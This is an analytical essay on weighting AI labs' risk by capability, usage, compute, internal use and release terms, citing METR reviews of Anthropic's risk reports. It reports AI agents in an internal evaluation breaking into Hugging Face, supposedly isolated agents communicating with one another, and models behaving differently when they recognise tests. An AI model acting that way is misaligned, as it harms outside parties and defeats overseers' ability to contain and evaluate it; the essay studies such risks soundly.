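Take a lab with a 1% risk of disaster. If θ is 1 and the lab doubles its performance, s falls from 99 to 49.5, and the risk rises to 1 in 50.5, or about 2%. To get back to 1%, the lab has to double X^α, which takes four times the safety effort if α is 0.5. Other values of θ give very different results:

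| θ | Risk after performance doubles | Safety effort needed to keep the risk at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.7% | Half as much |
| 0 | 1% | The same |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | Twice as much |
| 1 | 2.0% | 4 times as much |
| 2 | 3.9% | 16 times as much |

θ could be negative if customers refused to buy unsafe products. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

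A growing lab can supply some of the extra effort. Suppose performance and safety each double when the computing power devoted to them quadruples. A lab that quadruples the computing power for both keeps the same odds of avoiding disaster if θ is 1, but halves those odds if θ is 2. In the second case, the lab would become more dangerous with each generation of models even if it always devoted the same share of its computing power to safety, and a rater who scored it on that share would miss the increase in danger.

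The equation's numbers are assumed, not estimated. Jensen and colleagues try different values of θ to see what follows, and they point out that there is far less research on how safety scales with computing power than on how performance does. They also assume that a disaster does the same damage however capable the system is. If θ were 1 and both performance and the damage doubled, the same safety effort would leave about four times the expected harm.

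Whether a rater should adjust for both effects depends on what the practice score measures. Grades for policies and testing programmes mostly measure effort, so they miss the extra difficulty of making a strong model safe. Gray Swan's attack success rates measure results, so they already reflect any extra difficulty of protecting stronger models, and a rater who adjusted them for it would count it twice.

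A more capable lab may also be better able to pay for safety. In Jensen and colleagues' simulations, a lab that gets a large enough subsidy pulls so far ahead that it can stop worrying about rivals and spend heavily on safety, and the risk of disaster falls towards zero. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk, because the lab spends much of it on racing. So how careful the leading labs are has to be judged from their practice scores, not predicted from their capability weights.

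### Having a model and building the next one

Two labs with equally capable models may still differ in how much danger they create, because one of them may be advancing faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the danger of having a model from the danger of moving to a stronger one. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is concerned with catastrophic failures and loss of control, and leaves out deliberate misuse. The hazard rate is the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not yet happened:

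**hazard rate = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)**

State hazard, h, is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in use. Step hazard, k, is the danger from each unit of capability gained. It arises because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model. Both hazards depend on how capable the model already is. Speed is the number of units gained per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards.

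Suppose two labs have equally capable models, each with an invented state hazard of 0.2% a month. One lab has stopped training stronger models. The other gains 0.1 units of capability a month at an invented step hazard of 3% per unit, which adds 0.3% a month. Its total hazard is 0.5% a month, two and a half times the first lab's, although the two would tie on a leaderboard. A rater who accepts Gan's distinction would therefore want to know how fast a lab is advancing as well as how capable its models already are.

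A lab that trains a model as strong as the ones its rivals released six months ago probably faces fewer unknowns, since other people have already studied similar models. The model could still be unsafe, because a different training process can produce different flaws.

Gan states that the paper's figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. In the scenario, labs working at full speed take 18 months to get from models that automate machine-learning engineering to models that surpass human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Both numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that state and step hazard contribute equally and that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of that capability range. On the curve Gan fitted to this second assumption, the danger per unit of capability is nine times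 as high at the end of the range as at the start.

### Three weighting curves

A ninefold rise is one possible answer to the question of how quickly a lab's weight should grow with its capability. Suppose a rater scores capability from 0 to 100, and models become able to cause some grave harm at about 80. The rater could use any of three curves, each with a weight of 1 at the threshold:

- **Proportional:** a lab with twice the capability score gets twice the weight.
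- **Steeply rising:** the weight doubles every 10 points.
- **Step:** the weight is zero below 80 and 1 from there up.

Multiplying the weights by the practice deficits of three imaginary labs gives these weighted scores, where a higher number means more risk:

| Lab | Capability | Practice deficit | Proportional | Steep | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, just above the threshold | 81 | 40 | 41 | 43 | 40 |
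| Careless, just below it | 79 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 0 |
| Careless, far behind | 40 | 90 | 45 | 6 | 0 |

The careless lab at 79 looks about twice as risky as the careful one on the proportional and steep curves, but harmless on the step curve. The lab at 40 looks slightly riskier than the careful lab on the proportional curve, but its score on the steep curve is less than a seventh of the careful lab's.

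The right curve depends on the harm. Proportional weights make sense for harms that weak models can already cause, such as scam messages. A steep curve is more appropriate where greater capability raises both the failure rate and the damage. The case for a step is strongest when a harm requires a chain of skills. For example, a model that can guide a terrorist through every stage of making a pathogen except one may help little more than a library would.

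AI developers already use capability thresholds in their safety policies. Each threshold describes a dangerous ability that a model might gain, and the developer promises stronger safeguards for models that reach it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes updated thresholds for automating AI research and development and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. (Some laws use a similar cut-off, based on the computing power used in training.) If a rater turned such a threshold into a weight, a lab just below it would get no weight for that danger, however bad its practices were.

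A strict capability threshold is hard to apply if nobody knows which side of it a model is on. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had extensive access to Anthropic's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under a strict threshold, that disagreement would decide whether Anthropic's safety practices got no weight or full weight.

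A better method is to weight a lab by the probability that its model is past the threshold. Suppose the capability scores in the table have a typical error of three points (one standard deviation). The lab at 79 then has about a 37% chance of truly being above 80, and the lab at 81 has about a 63% chance. Multiplying those chances by the practice deficits gives 33 for the careless lab and 25 for the careful one, so the careless lab again ranks as riskier.

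A strict step would also give labs a reason to test their models less thoroughly, since a poorly tested model will appear to be below the threshold. Because each lab writes its own thresholds, a rater would need to apply the same threshold to all of them.

I would also give some weight to labs that are clearly below a threshold. One limitation Anthropic lists for its analysis of misalignment is that relevant capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. If that happens, a lab could go from well below a threshold to well above it in a single training run.

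### Low risk because of low capability

In October 2026, METR published a separate review of the claims about misalignment in Anthropic's risk report. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

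The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's feedback.

Anthropic has the best grade for safety practices in the Future of Life Institute's index, so if METR is right, even the top-rated lab's practices were not the main thing keeping this risk low. Good safeguards can keep a risk low as models improve, as long as the safeguards improve too. But if the risk is low only because the models can't yet do much harm, that protection will disappear as they get stronger.

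The protection already seems to be weakening. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied partly on limited capabilities when it agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its own rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

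It has also become harder to show that a model's capabilities are limited. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. The models had reached the top of the scale on most autonomy tests, so the case depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff. A rater who gives a lab a low weight for limited capability needs better evidence than a small staff survey.

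### How far behind are the laggards?

Most estimates of the capability gap compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer or its partners. This comparison misses closed models that lag behind the best, but it covers some of the companies with low safety grades, such as Z.ai.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The lag depends partly on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag will grow by a day each day until a stronger open-weight model appears.

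The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind the October estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

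The lag doesn't seem to be shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of around three months as of October 2025 and four months as of May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they can see.

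A lag of a few months can mean a small discount or a large one. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Mozilla's analysis gives a slower doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. If the best closed model has a weight of 1, the open-weight leaders would get:

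| Weight in proportion to | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| Score on Raschka's index | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Time horizon, doubling every 5.5 months | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The time-horizon rows assume that each model is as many days behind on task length as on Raschka's index. A failure rate only 14% higher than the leader's would cancel the benefit of Amazon's lag under the first measure, while under the last the rate would have to be about three times the leader's.

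### What happens when the laggard catches up?

The weights in the table are for a single day, but a lab six months behind the frontier may have today's frontier capabilities by next summer. Suppose the frontier labs cross a danger threshold today and a laggard will cross it in six months. On a step curve, the laggard's weight averages 0.5 over the first year and is 1 after that. A lab that will cross in three months should get 0.75 for the coming year, even though its weight based only on today's models would be zero.

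But the delay gives other people time to prepare. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) said in late October that AI's cyber risks had started to materialise after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures. Lambert's best guess was that work on patching the internet had also sped up and drawn in more people and resources. If defenders fix a flaw before the laggard's model can find it, the model has one fewer way to do harm.

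But patching can also create an opening for attackers. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model reverse-engineered the fixes to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. More than 200 million people use the browser (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). This was a controlled test, but it suggests that a head start helps only if fixes reach users quickly.

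The value of the delay also depends on how fast defences improve compared with how much worse the laggard's practices are. Suppose a laggard's models fail four times as often as the frontier lab's did at the same level of capability, and defenders halve the damage from each failure every three months. After six months, each failure does a quarter of the original damage, so the laggard causes as much harm per use as the frontier lab did. If defenders need two years to halve the damage, each failure still does 84% of the original damage after six months, and the laggard causes more than three times as much harm per use.

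Software companies can sometimes patch a flaw within days. Developing and stockpiling a vaccine usually takes much longer. Being a few months behind should therefore reduce a lab's weight more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

For loss of control, the delay helps if researchers learn how to make models safer in the meantime. At the rate of learning in Gan's scenario, six more months of safety research would cut the hazard at a given capability to about 60% of what it was. A laggard would get the full benefit only if other labs published what they learned and it applied the lessons, and a laggard with poor practices may not apply them.

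### Choosing a yardstick

A rater comparing many labs could start with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 the next month.

The index has no natural zero, so a rater can't treat a model that scores 160 as twice as capable as one that scores 80. Differences between scores are more informative than ratios. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models in early 2026, which corresponded to about four months of progress. A rater who wanted the weight to double with every four months of progress would therefore double it about every 8 points. A model 5 points behind the leader would then get about 65% of the leader's weight.

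General scores can hide differences in particular skills. When Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones, which the best closed models handled relatively well. The longer lag in cybersecurity gives raters another reason to use a specialised index where one exists.

METR's time horizons have a more natural unit, since a ten-hour task is twice as long as a five-hour one. That makes them easier to use in a formula that multiplies. They also seem relevant to loss of control, because a model that can work alone for a day has more opportunity to do damage before anyone notices. But they come largely from software tasks, so they are weak evidence of whether a model can help make a pathogen. A model with twice the time horizon also isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. And Kinniment and colleagues warn in the full title of their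 update that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Tests of dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring what a rater wants to know, and they are the natural basis for a step in the weighting. Their results are also the hardest to compare across labs, because labs often design and run their own tests. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may be more common than it believes. Once models get nearly every question right, a test can no longer show how far past the threshold they are.

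I would set the weight for each kind of harm using tests of dangerous capabilities where comparable results exist and a general capability index where they don't. A rater should also check whether the order of the labs changes with a different measure of capability or with weights that rise faster with capability. If it does, the ranking depends on a choice that current evidence can't settle.

Public leaderboards leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A frontier lab's staff may be using a much stronger model than its customers can, so a rater who relies on public scores will tend to give the leading labs too little weight.

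## How should users, computing power and release terms count?

The formula for risk contributed includes volume of use, and two labs can compare very differently depending on how volume is measured. By one outside estimate, OpenAI's ChatGPT had about four and a half times as many monthly users as Anthropic's Claude in May 2026. But OpenAI had only about one and a half times as much computing power as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Anthropic now probably has higher revenue. Using just one of these measures for every kind of harm would make some comparisons badly wrong.

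### Matching the measure to the harm

User counts suit harms to the users themselves, such as bad medical advice or a poor response to someone in distress. The count and the failure rate have to cover the same period. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning is a weekly rate, while Google counts Gemini's users by the month. If the same rate held for Gemini, and half of its billion monthly users opened it in a given week, about 750,000 people would show those signs that week. A rater who multiplied the weekly rate by the monthly count would get 1.5 million.

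User counts are much less useful for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. One person may ask a chatbot for a recipe once a week while another keeps twenty agents writing and running code all day, yet both count as one user. Businesses differ even more. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million in the year to September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

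For accidents by agents, the natural measure is agent-hours, since every hour of work is another chance to delete the wrong files or email the wrong person. Comparable figures are hard to find, so a rater will usually have to fall back on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Developers outside Google can use its models through an interface called an API. In October 2026, that interface handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, 40% more than three months earlier, as Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports. If a typical agent got through 5 million tokens an hour, this traffic would equal about 380,000 agents working around the clock. At 50 million tokens an hour, it would equal only 38,000. (Both rates are invented.)

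Counting tokens also gives the same weight to harmless and dangerous work. A model that summarises a long novel may use more tokens than one that deletes a company's database. A better measure would count only actions with effects outside the conversation, such as payments, emails and changes to files, but developers would have to agree on what to count.

Computing power is a suitable weight for dangers that depend on everything a lab runs, whoever is using it. Loss of control is the main example, because a model could escape its developer's control during research as well as in a public product. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts each lab's chips into an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by comparing how many 8-bit operations each chip can do per second. Google's TPUv7 chip can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million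 H100s.

This unit measures what the chips could do at full speed, not how much work the models did. A lab that halves the computing power needed for each task can do twice as many tasks on the same chips. The total also includes capacity used to train new models, which isn't use in the ordinary sense, though in Gan's model the step to a stronger model is a separate hazard.

Revenue is the weakest of the four measures because it depends on prices as well as use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, even though price reductions and discounts lowered it by some $600 million. Without those reductions, revenue would have grown by about 52% for the same use. The distortion is larger between companies. If one lab charges a tenth as much per token as another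 and both earn the same revenue, the cheaper lab's models handle ten times as many tokens.

Revenue also leaves out people who don't pay, and a chatbot can give them dangerous advice just as easily as it can paying users. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users but only a little over 100 million paying ones, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

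Some reported AI revenue has little to do with a company's own models. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, reported $7.6 billion in AI revenue for the third quarter of 2026. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the growth in that revenue partly to computing leases and to reported deals with Anthropic and Google. When Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX and runs Claude on them, any resulting risk should count as Anthropic's, but the rent appears in SpaceX's accounts.

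Changes in one company's revenue can still indicate changes in usage if its prices are fairly stable and it charges by use. Anthropic partly fits that description. Most of its third-quarter revenue came from token usage and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

### Figures for the nine rated companies

The table gives the best available figures for the companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* collects user counts from companies and outside estimators. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates computing power for five American labs, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* adds Anthropic's recent spending. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives the cloud revenue of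 Google's parent company. H100e stands for H100 equivalents, and Q3 means July to September.

| Company | Users | Computing power or spending | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 245 million monthly (May 2026, outside estimate) | 1.19 million H100e (December 2025); nearly $10 billion spent (Q3 2026) | $17.0 billion (Q3 2026) |
| OpenAI | 1.2 billion weekly (December 2026) | 1.74 million H100e (December 2025); about $50 billion planned for 2026 | Gap; $105 billion a year combined with Anthropic (August 2026) |
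| Google DeepMind | Over 1 billion monthly for Gemini (October 2026) | 1.58 million H100e (December 2025) | Gap; Google Cloud as a whole had $30.7 billion (Q3 2026) |
| Meta | 1 billion monthly (May 2025) | 1.00 million H100e (December 2025) | Gap |
| Z.ai | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Alibaba Cloud | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| xAI | 117 million monthly (March 2026) | 0.62 million H100e (December 2025) | $7.6 billion, including computing leases (Q3 2026) |
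| DeepSeek | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Mistral | Gap | Gap | Gap |

A gap in the table means that no recent comparable figure turned up, and a rater should not read it as a small number.

Developers count users differently. OpenAI counts weekly users of ChatGPT, which is a stricter measure than the monthly counts Google and Meta use. Google announced 900 million monthly users for Gemini in May 2026, but the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, estimated 662 million. It estimated about 1.1 billion for ChatGPT and 245 million for Claude. Anthropic publishes no total of its own, and Meta hasn't updated its figure since May 2025. SpaceX doesn't explain how its count for Grok, xAI's chatbot, treats people who use Grok inside the social network X.

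The computing figures count the chips each lab used, whether or not it owned them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Ranking labs by ownership would put both near zero and credit the cloud companies with computing power that the two labs use. It would also overstate Google DeepMind's computing power, since Google owns far more chips than the lab uses. Epoch AI's best guess is that the lab uses slightly under half of Google's chips.

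These estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, so the lab may well have had more computing power than OpenAI. Some use of OpenAI's models may also be missing, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does not yet have a separate category for the computing power that Microsoft uses to serve them.

The computing figures are also a year old, and OpenAI's spending on computing triples annually while Anthropic's quadruples. Newer spending figures are hard to compare because Anthropic's, nearly $40 billion a year, is extrapolated from its third quarter, while OpenAI's $50 billion is a commitment for the whole of 2026. About half of Anthropic's spending went on short-term deals, which cost significantly more than long-term ones, so it got less computing power than the total suggests.

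Nobody in this group reports OpenAI's revenue separately, but a rough estimate is possible. Epoch AI (2026) puts the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion as of August. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualized, is $68 billion, which leaves a little under $40 billion for OpenAI. The two figures may be based on different accounting, so the estimate only suggests that Anthropic earns more from far fewer users.

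The four companies with no figures are all among the bottom five in the safety index. A rater could therefore compute exposure for most companies with good grades but hardly any with bad ones. Epoch AI says it focuses on American labs mainly because it knows the American industry better.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and MiniMax combined. China's six leading AI firms also earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. These figures suggest that the Chinese companies' models get much less use on the companies' own servers, but we can infer almost nothing from them about how much people use the downloadable models elsewhere.

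### Internal use

A lab can cause harm without releasing anything. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In its August investigation, METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. No customer had asked for the attack, and it didn't depend on any public release.

A rater who measured exposure by public users would have given this activity a weight of zero. So would a rater who used revenue, since OpenAI was not selling the agents' work. Of the measures in the table, only computing power includes this activity, and it combines it with everything else the lab does.

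Internal activity is too large to ignore. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly in 2025 between research and development and serving its products. Half of OpenAI's estimated total for December is about 870,000 H100 equivalents, which is more than xAI's total. Much of the research and development share went to experiments and training rather than agents, so it doesn't translate directly into agent-hours.

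Agents are becoming a larger part of internal work. Epoch AI reports that, as of October 2026, coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month, which would multiply it by eight in three months. ChatGPT's weekly users, by contrast, grew by half between October 2025 and December 2026.

Rijo reports that Anthropic, in its amended share-sale filing in November, warned investors that it may imminently meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If internal use of models also speeds up research, a lab could reach dangerous capabilities sooner and have less time to test each step, even if no customers use the new models.

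Internal use needs its own weight because it can differ from public use in all three factors of the formula. Staff may work with stronger models than customers can get, and may run them without some of the public version's safeguards, for example to find out how dangerous a model could be. Their agents can also be close to sensitive systems. OpenAI disclosed that five agents in the July evaluation ran commands on its research computers, according to a passage that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November.

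Suppose a lab's customers use 100 million agent-hours a month, with one serious accident in every 10 million hours. That makes ten accidents. Its staff use only 5 million agent-hours, but with stronger models and fewer safeguards, so there is one accident in every million hours, or five in all. If each internal accident does four times as much damage, internal use causes two thirds of the total harm from less than 5% of the hours:

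| Use | Agent-hours | Accidents | Damage per accident | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 100 million | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Internal | 5 million | 5 | 4 | 20 |

Using AI agents inside a lab could easily be safer than releasing them to the public. A lab has fewer employees than customers and knows them better. It can also watch its employees' agents closely and switch them off without breaking a contract. A lab that does this well might have a much lower accident rate internally than in public, and it should get credit for that in its practice score.

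Agent-hours may also understate the danger when a lab runs many copies of the same model at once, because one flaw can affect them all and they can act on one another's work. In the Hugging Face incident, according to METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another. An estimate based on the mistakes of agents working alone would probably have missed a joint attack by hundreds of them.

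Raters would need better information from developers to use a separate internal weight. Epoch AI's data separates computing for research and development from other computing at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, but only for 2025. Developers could publish how many agent-hours their staff use each quarter and how often staff have to stop an agent. Until they do, a rater could start with the share of computing power used for research and development, and give a wide range for how much of it runs agents.

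### From internal use to open weights

A lab's release terms affect how many people use a model and what the lab can do when a user misuses it. Release commonly has four stages, though a lab may skip some.

At the first stage, only the lab's staff can use the model. The people who could misuse it are employees, intruders who get into the lab's systems, and thieves who copy the model's weights. The lab can in principle record everything the model does, and it can end the risk by shutting the model down, unless somebody has stolen a copy. Most of the danger at this stage comes from accidents and theft, and the number of public users doesn't indicate how likely or harmful those are.

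The second stage extends access to selected partners. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to chosen organisations so that they could secure their own software. At this stage, the partners' employees can use the model, and so can anyone who breaks into a partner's network. Because the lab knows every partner, it can set conditions, look for suspicious use and cut off an account. But it can't take back what a partner has learned from the model, and a list of unpatched software flaws remains dangerous if attackers get it, even after the partner loses access.

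Restricted access can also reduce harm when the partners use the model for defence. They may fix flaws before the wider public gets a comparable model, so a rater should count that benefit when estimating the severity of later attacks that would exploit those flaws.

Claude Fable 5 reached the third stage, a public service with safeguards, in June 2026. Anthropic's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. At this stage, anyone who can open an account and get past the safeguards may be able to misuse the model. The lab can still monitor requests, ban users and improve its safeguards for everyone at once. It can also withdraw the model, so the US government was able to order Fable 5's suspension.

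A developer may not be able to fully withdraw a model it offers as a service, because rivals can train their own models on its answers. Epoch AI describes Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, did this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens. By comparison, developers have used only about 4 billion tokens to train smaller models in some of the skills of DeepSeek's R1 model.

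That R1 experiment suggests such copying can preserve much of a model's skill. R1 scored 97.3% on a mathematics test and 71.5% on difficult science questions. A much smaller model trained on its answers scored 94.3% and 62.1%, while the smallest version scored 83.9% and only 33.8%. Suspending a public service would not remove the skills that other models had already learned from it, and those models may also lack the original's safeguards.

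At the fourth stage, the lab publishes the weights. Mistral did this with its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, and Moonshot AI with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Anyone with suitable hardware can now run these models, and people with enough skill can retrain them to comply with requests they originally refused. The lab can monitor use only on its own service, and if it publishes a safer version, it can't make anyone switch to it.

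Hardware still keeps some people from running large open-weight models. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so storing it requires at least 13 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. People can rent these chips by the hour, though, or compress the weights further so that they need fewer. A company that hosts the model can monitor its own customers, but a determined attacker can run it somewhere that nobody is monitoring.

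A single penalty for open weights would exaggerate some risks and understate others. Suppose 1,000 people try to use a model for an attack. If a hosted service stops 98% of them, 20 get help. If they all download the weights and remove the safeguards instead, as many as 1,000 could get help, fifty times as many. But a person in distress who uses the same model through an ordinary app has no reason to remove its safeguards. A large extra weight for open release therefore makes sense for deliberate misuse, but much less sense for accidental harm to users.

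How long a lab keeps control of a model also matters. If a lab offers a model as a service and discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, it can block that ability the same day. If it has released the weights, people may keep using the same version for another two years, giving attackers 25 months instead of one. The later months may count for less, because defences improve and stronger models make the old one less attractive. Still, a rater who looks only at this quarter's use will underestimate the risk from weights the lab can't recall.

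Release terms apply to individual models, and companies often change their release policies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for openness in 2024, but by April 2026 the company reportedly intended to release its next generation closed at first, with open versions to follow eventually. Among Chinese companies, Alibaba showed signs of moving towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones. A rater who labelled each company "open" or "closed" would overlook older weights that remain in circulation after the company changes its policy.

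### How far open weights reach

A developer's own user count can miss most of the people who use its open-weight models. Suppose a lab has 5 million users on its own app, and 200 other companies each build its model into a service with 500,000 customers. Assuming no overlap, those services add 100 million users, and the lab's own count covers less than 5% of the total.

A small lab's spending on computing doesn't limit how widely its open-weight model can run, because other companies can run the model on their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of them. Most of the rest were in use for other work, but any company with spare capacity could use it to run an open-weight model.

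Evidence on adoption is patchy. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. In July 2026, the five models that processed the most tokens per week there were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. DeepSeek and Z.ai have low grades in the Future of Life Institute's index.

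That result doesn't mean that DeepSeek's models are used more than Anthropic's, because most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter, as Epoch AI points out. Businesses also tend to choose cheap models for routine work such as summaries and data extraction, where a failure usually does less damage per token than one by an agent with access to a company's systems.

Spending data from the American payments company Ramp suggests that businesses' interest in open models is low but growing. Fortune (2026) reports that, among Ramp customers that spend money on AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open-source and Chinese-developed models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. The data excludes companies that download a model and run it on their own machines, which is the use developers find hardest to see.

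Some of the adopters have very large customer bases. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen, and Cursor, an AI coding tool, has built a model on Moonshot AI's Kimi, according to another Fortune (2026) report. In November 2026, a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees named both companies, along with DoorDash, among the American businesses that use Chinese open-weight models. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to the news site The Record.

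The House report is good evidence that people use these models well beyond the developers' own apps, but weaker evidence of how much harm results. It calls for barring the models from federal contract work and building up American alternatives, and its concern is partly with China, which is a separate issue from open release. Running a downloaded model can also reduce some risks. For example, a business that keeps its data on its own servers can be more confident that a developer will not use it to train a competing product.

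Open weights are hard to withdraw in principle, and also in practice if removing them from existing software would take years. A company may build its software around a model, and other companies may depend on that software. A rater could treat the number of products that depend on a model as a warning sign, even when nobody can count their users.

Cursor adapted its model from Moonshot AI's Kimi, and SpaceX has since acquired Cursor, so it is also unclear which developer is responsible for the model. If it caused an accident, the flaw might come from Moonshot AI's original training or from Cursor's changes. A rater could list the model under both developers when looking for sources of risk, but should count it only once in the total. A table limited to the nine companies in the index would also leave out Moonshot AI, the maker of the leading open-weight model.

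*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025), advises policymakers to base their decisions on a detailed understanding of how people use Chinese open-weight models. An exposure score based on download counts alone would not reflect that use, because one download may serve a million people or sit unused, and automated systems may fetch the same files many times. Hosting companies could help by publishing how many tokens each open-weight model processes on their servers, without naming their customers. Adding those figures to the developer's own traffic would still miss private use, but it would be much better than counting the users of the developer's app.

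### Mistral's objection

Mistral replied that the Future of Life Institute's index penalises open models like its own. In a statement to Axios, the company argued that businesses can decide how to adapt and deploy these models and add the controls they need. It also warned of the danger of a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone, and called open, independently scrutinised models "the check on that concentration of power".

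The complaint is partly fair because an open-weight developer will lose marks wherever a rater expects it to check or monitor its users. But the lack of monitoring makes a real difference to risk, whatever the reason for it. Mistral's point about controls applies to a bank that wants to deploy a model safely, but a criminal is equally free to remove those controls.

Many of the index's indicators have nothing to do with release terms. An open-weight developer can protect whistleblowers, test for dangerous capabilities before it publishes a model, and explain what would make it hold one back. It can also answer a survey. Mistral and Z.ai both release open weights, but only Z.ai answered, and it scored higher. Openness may explain some of Mistral's low grade, but this comparison suggests it does not explain all of it.

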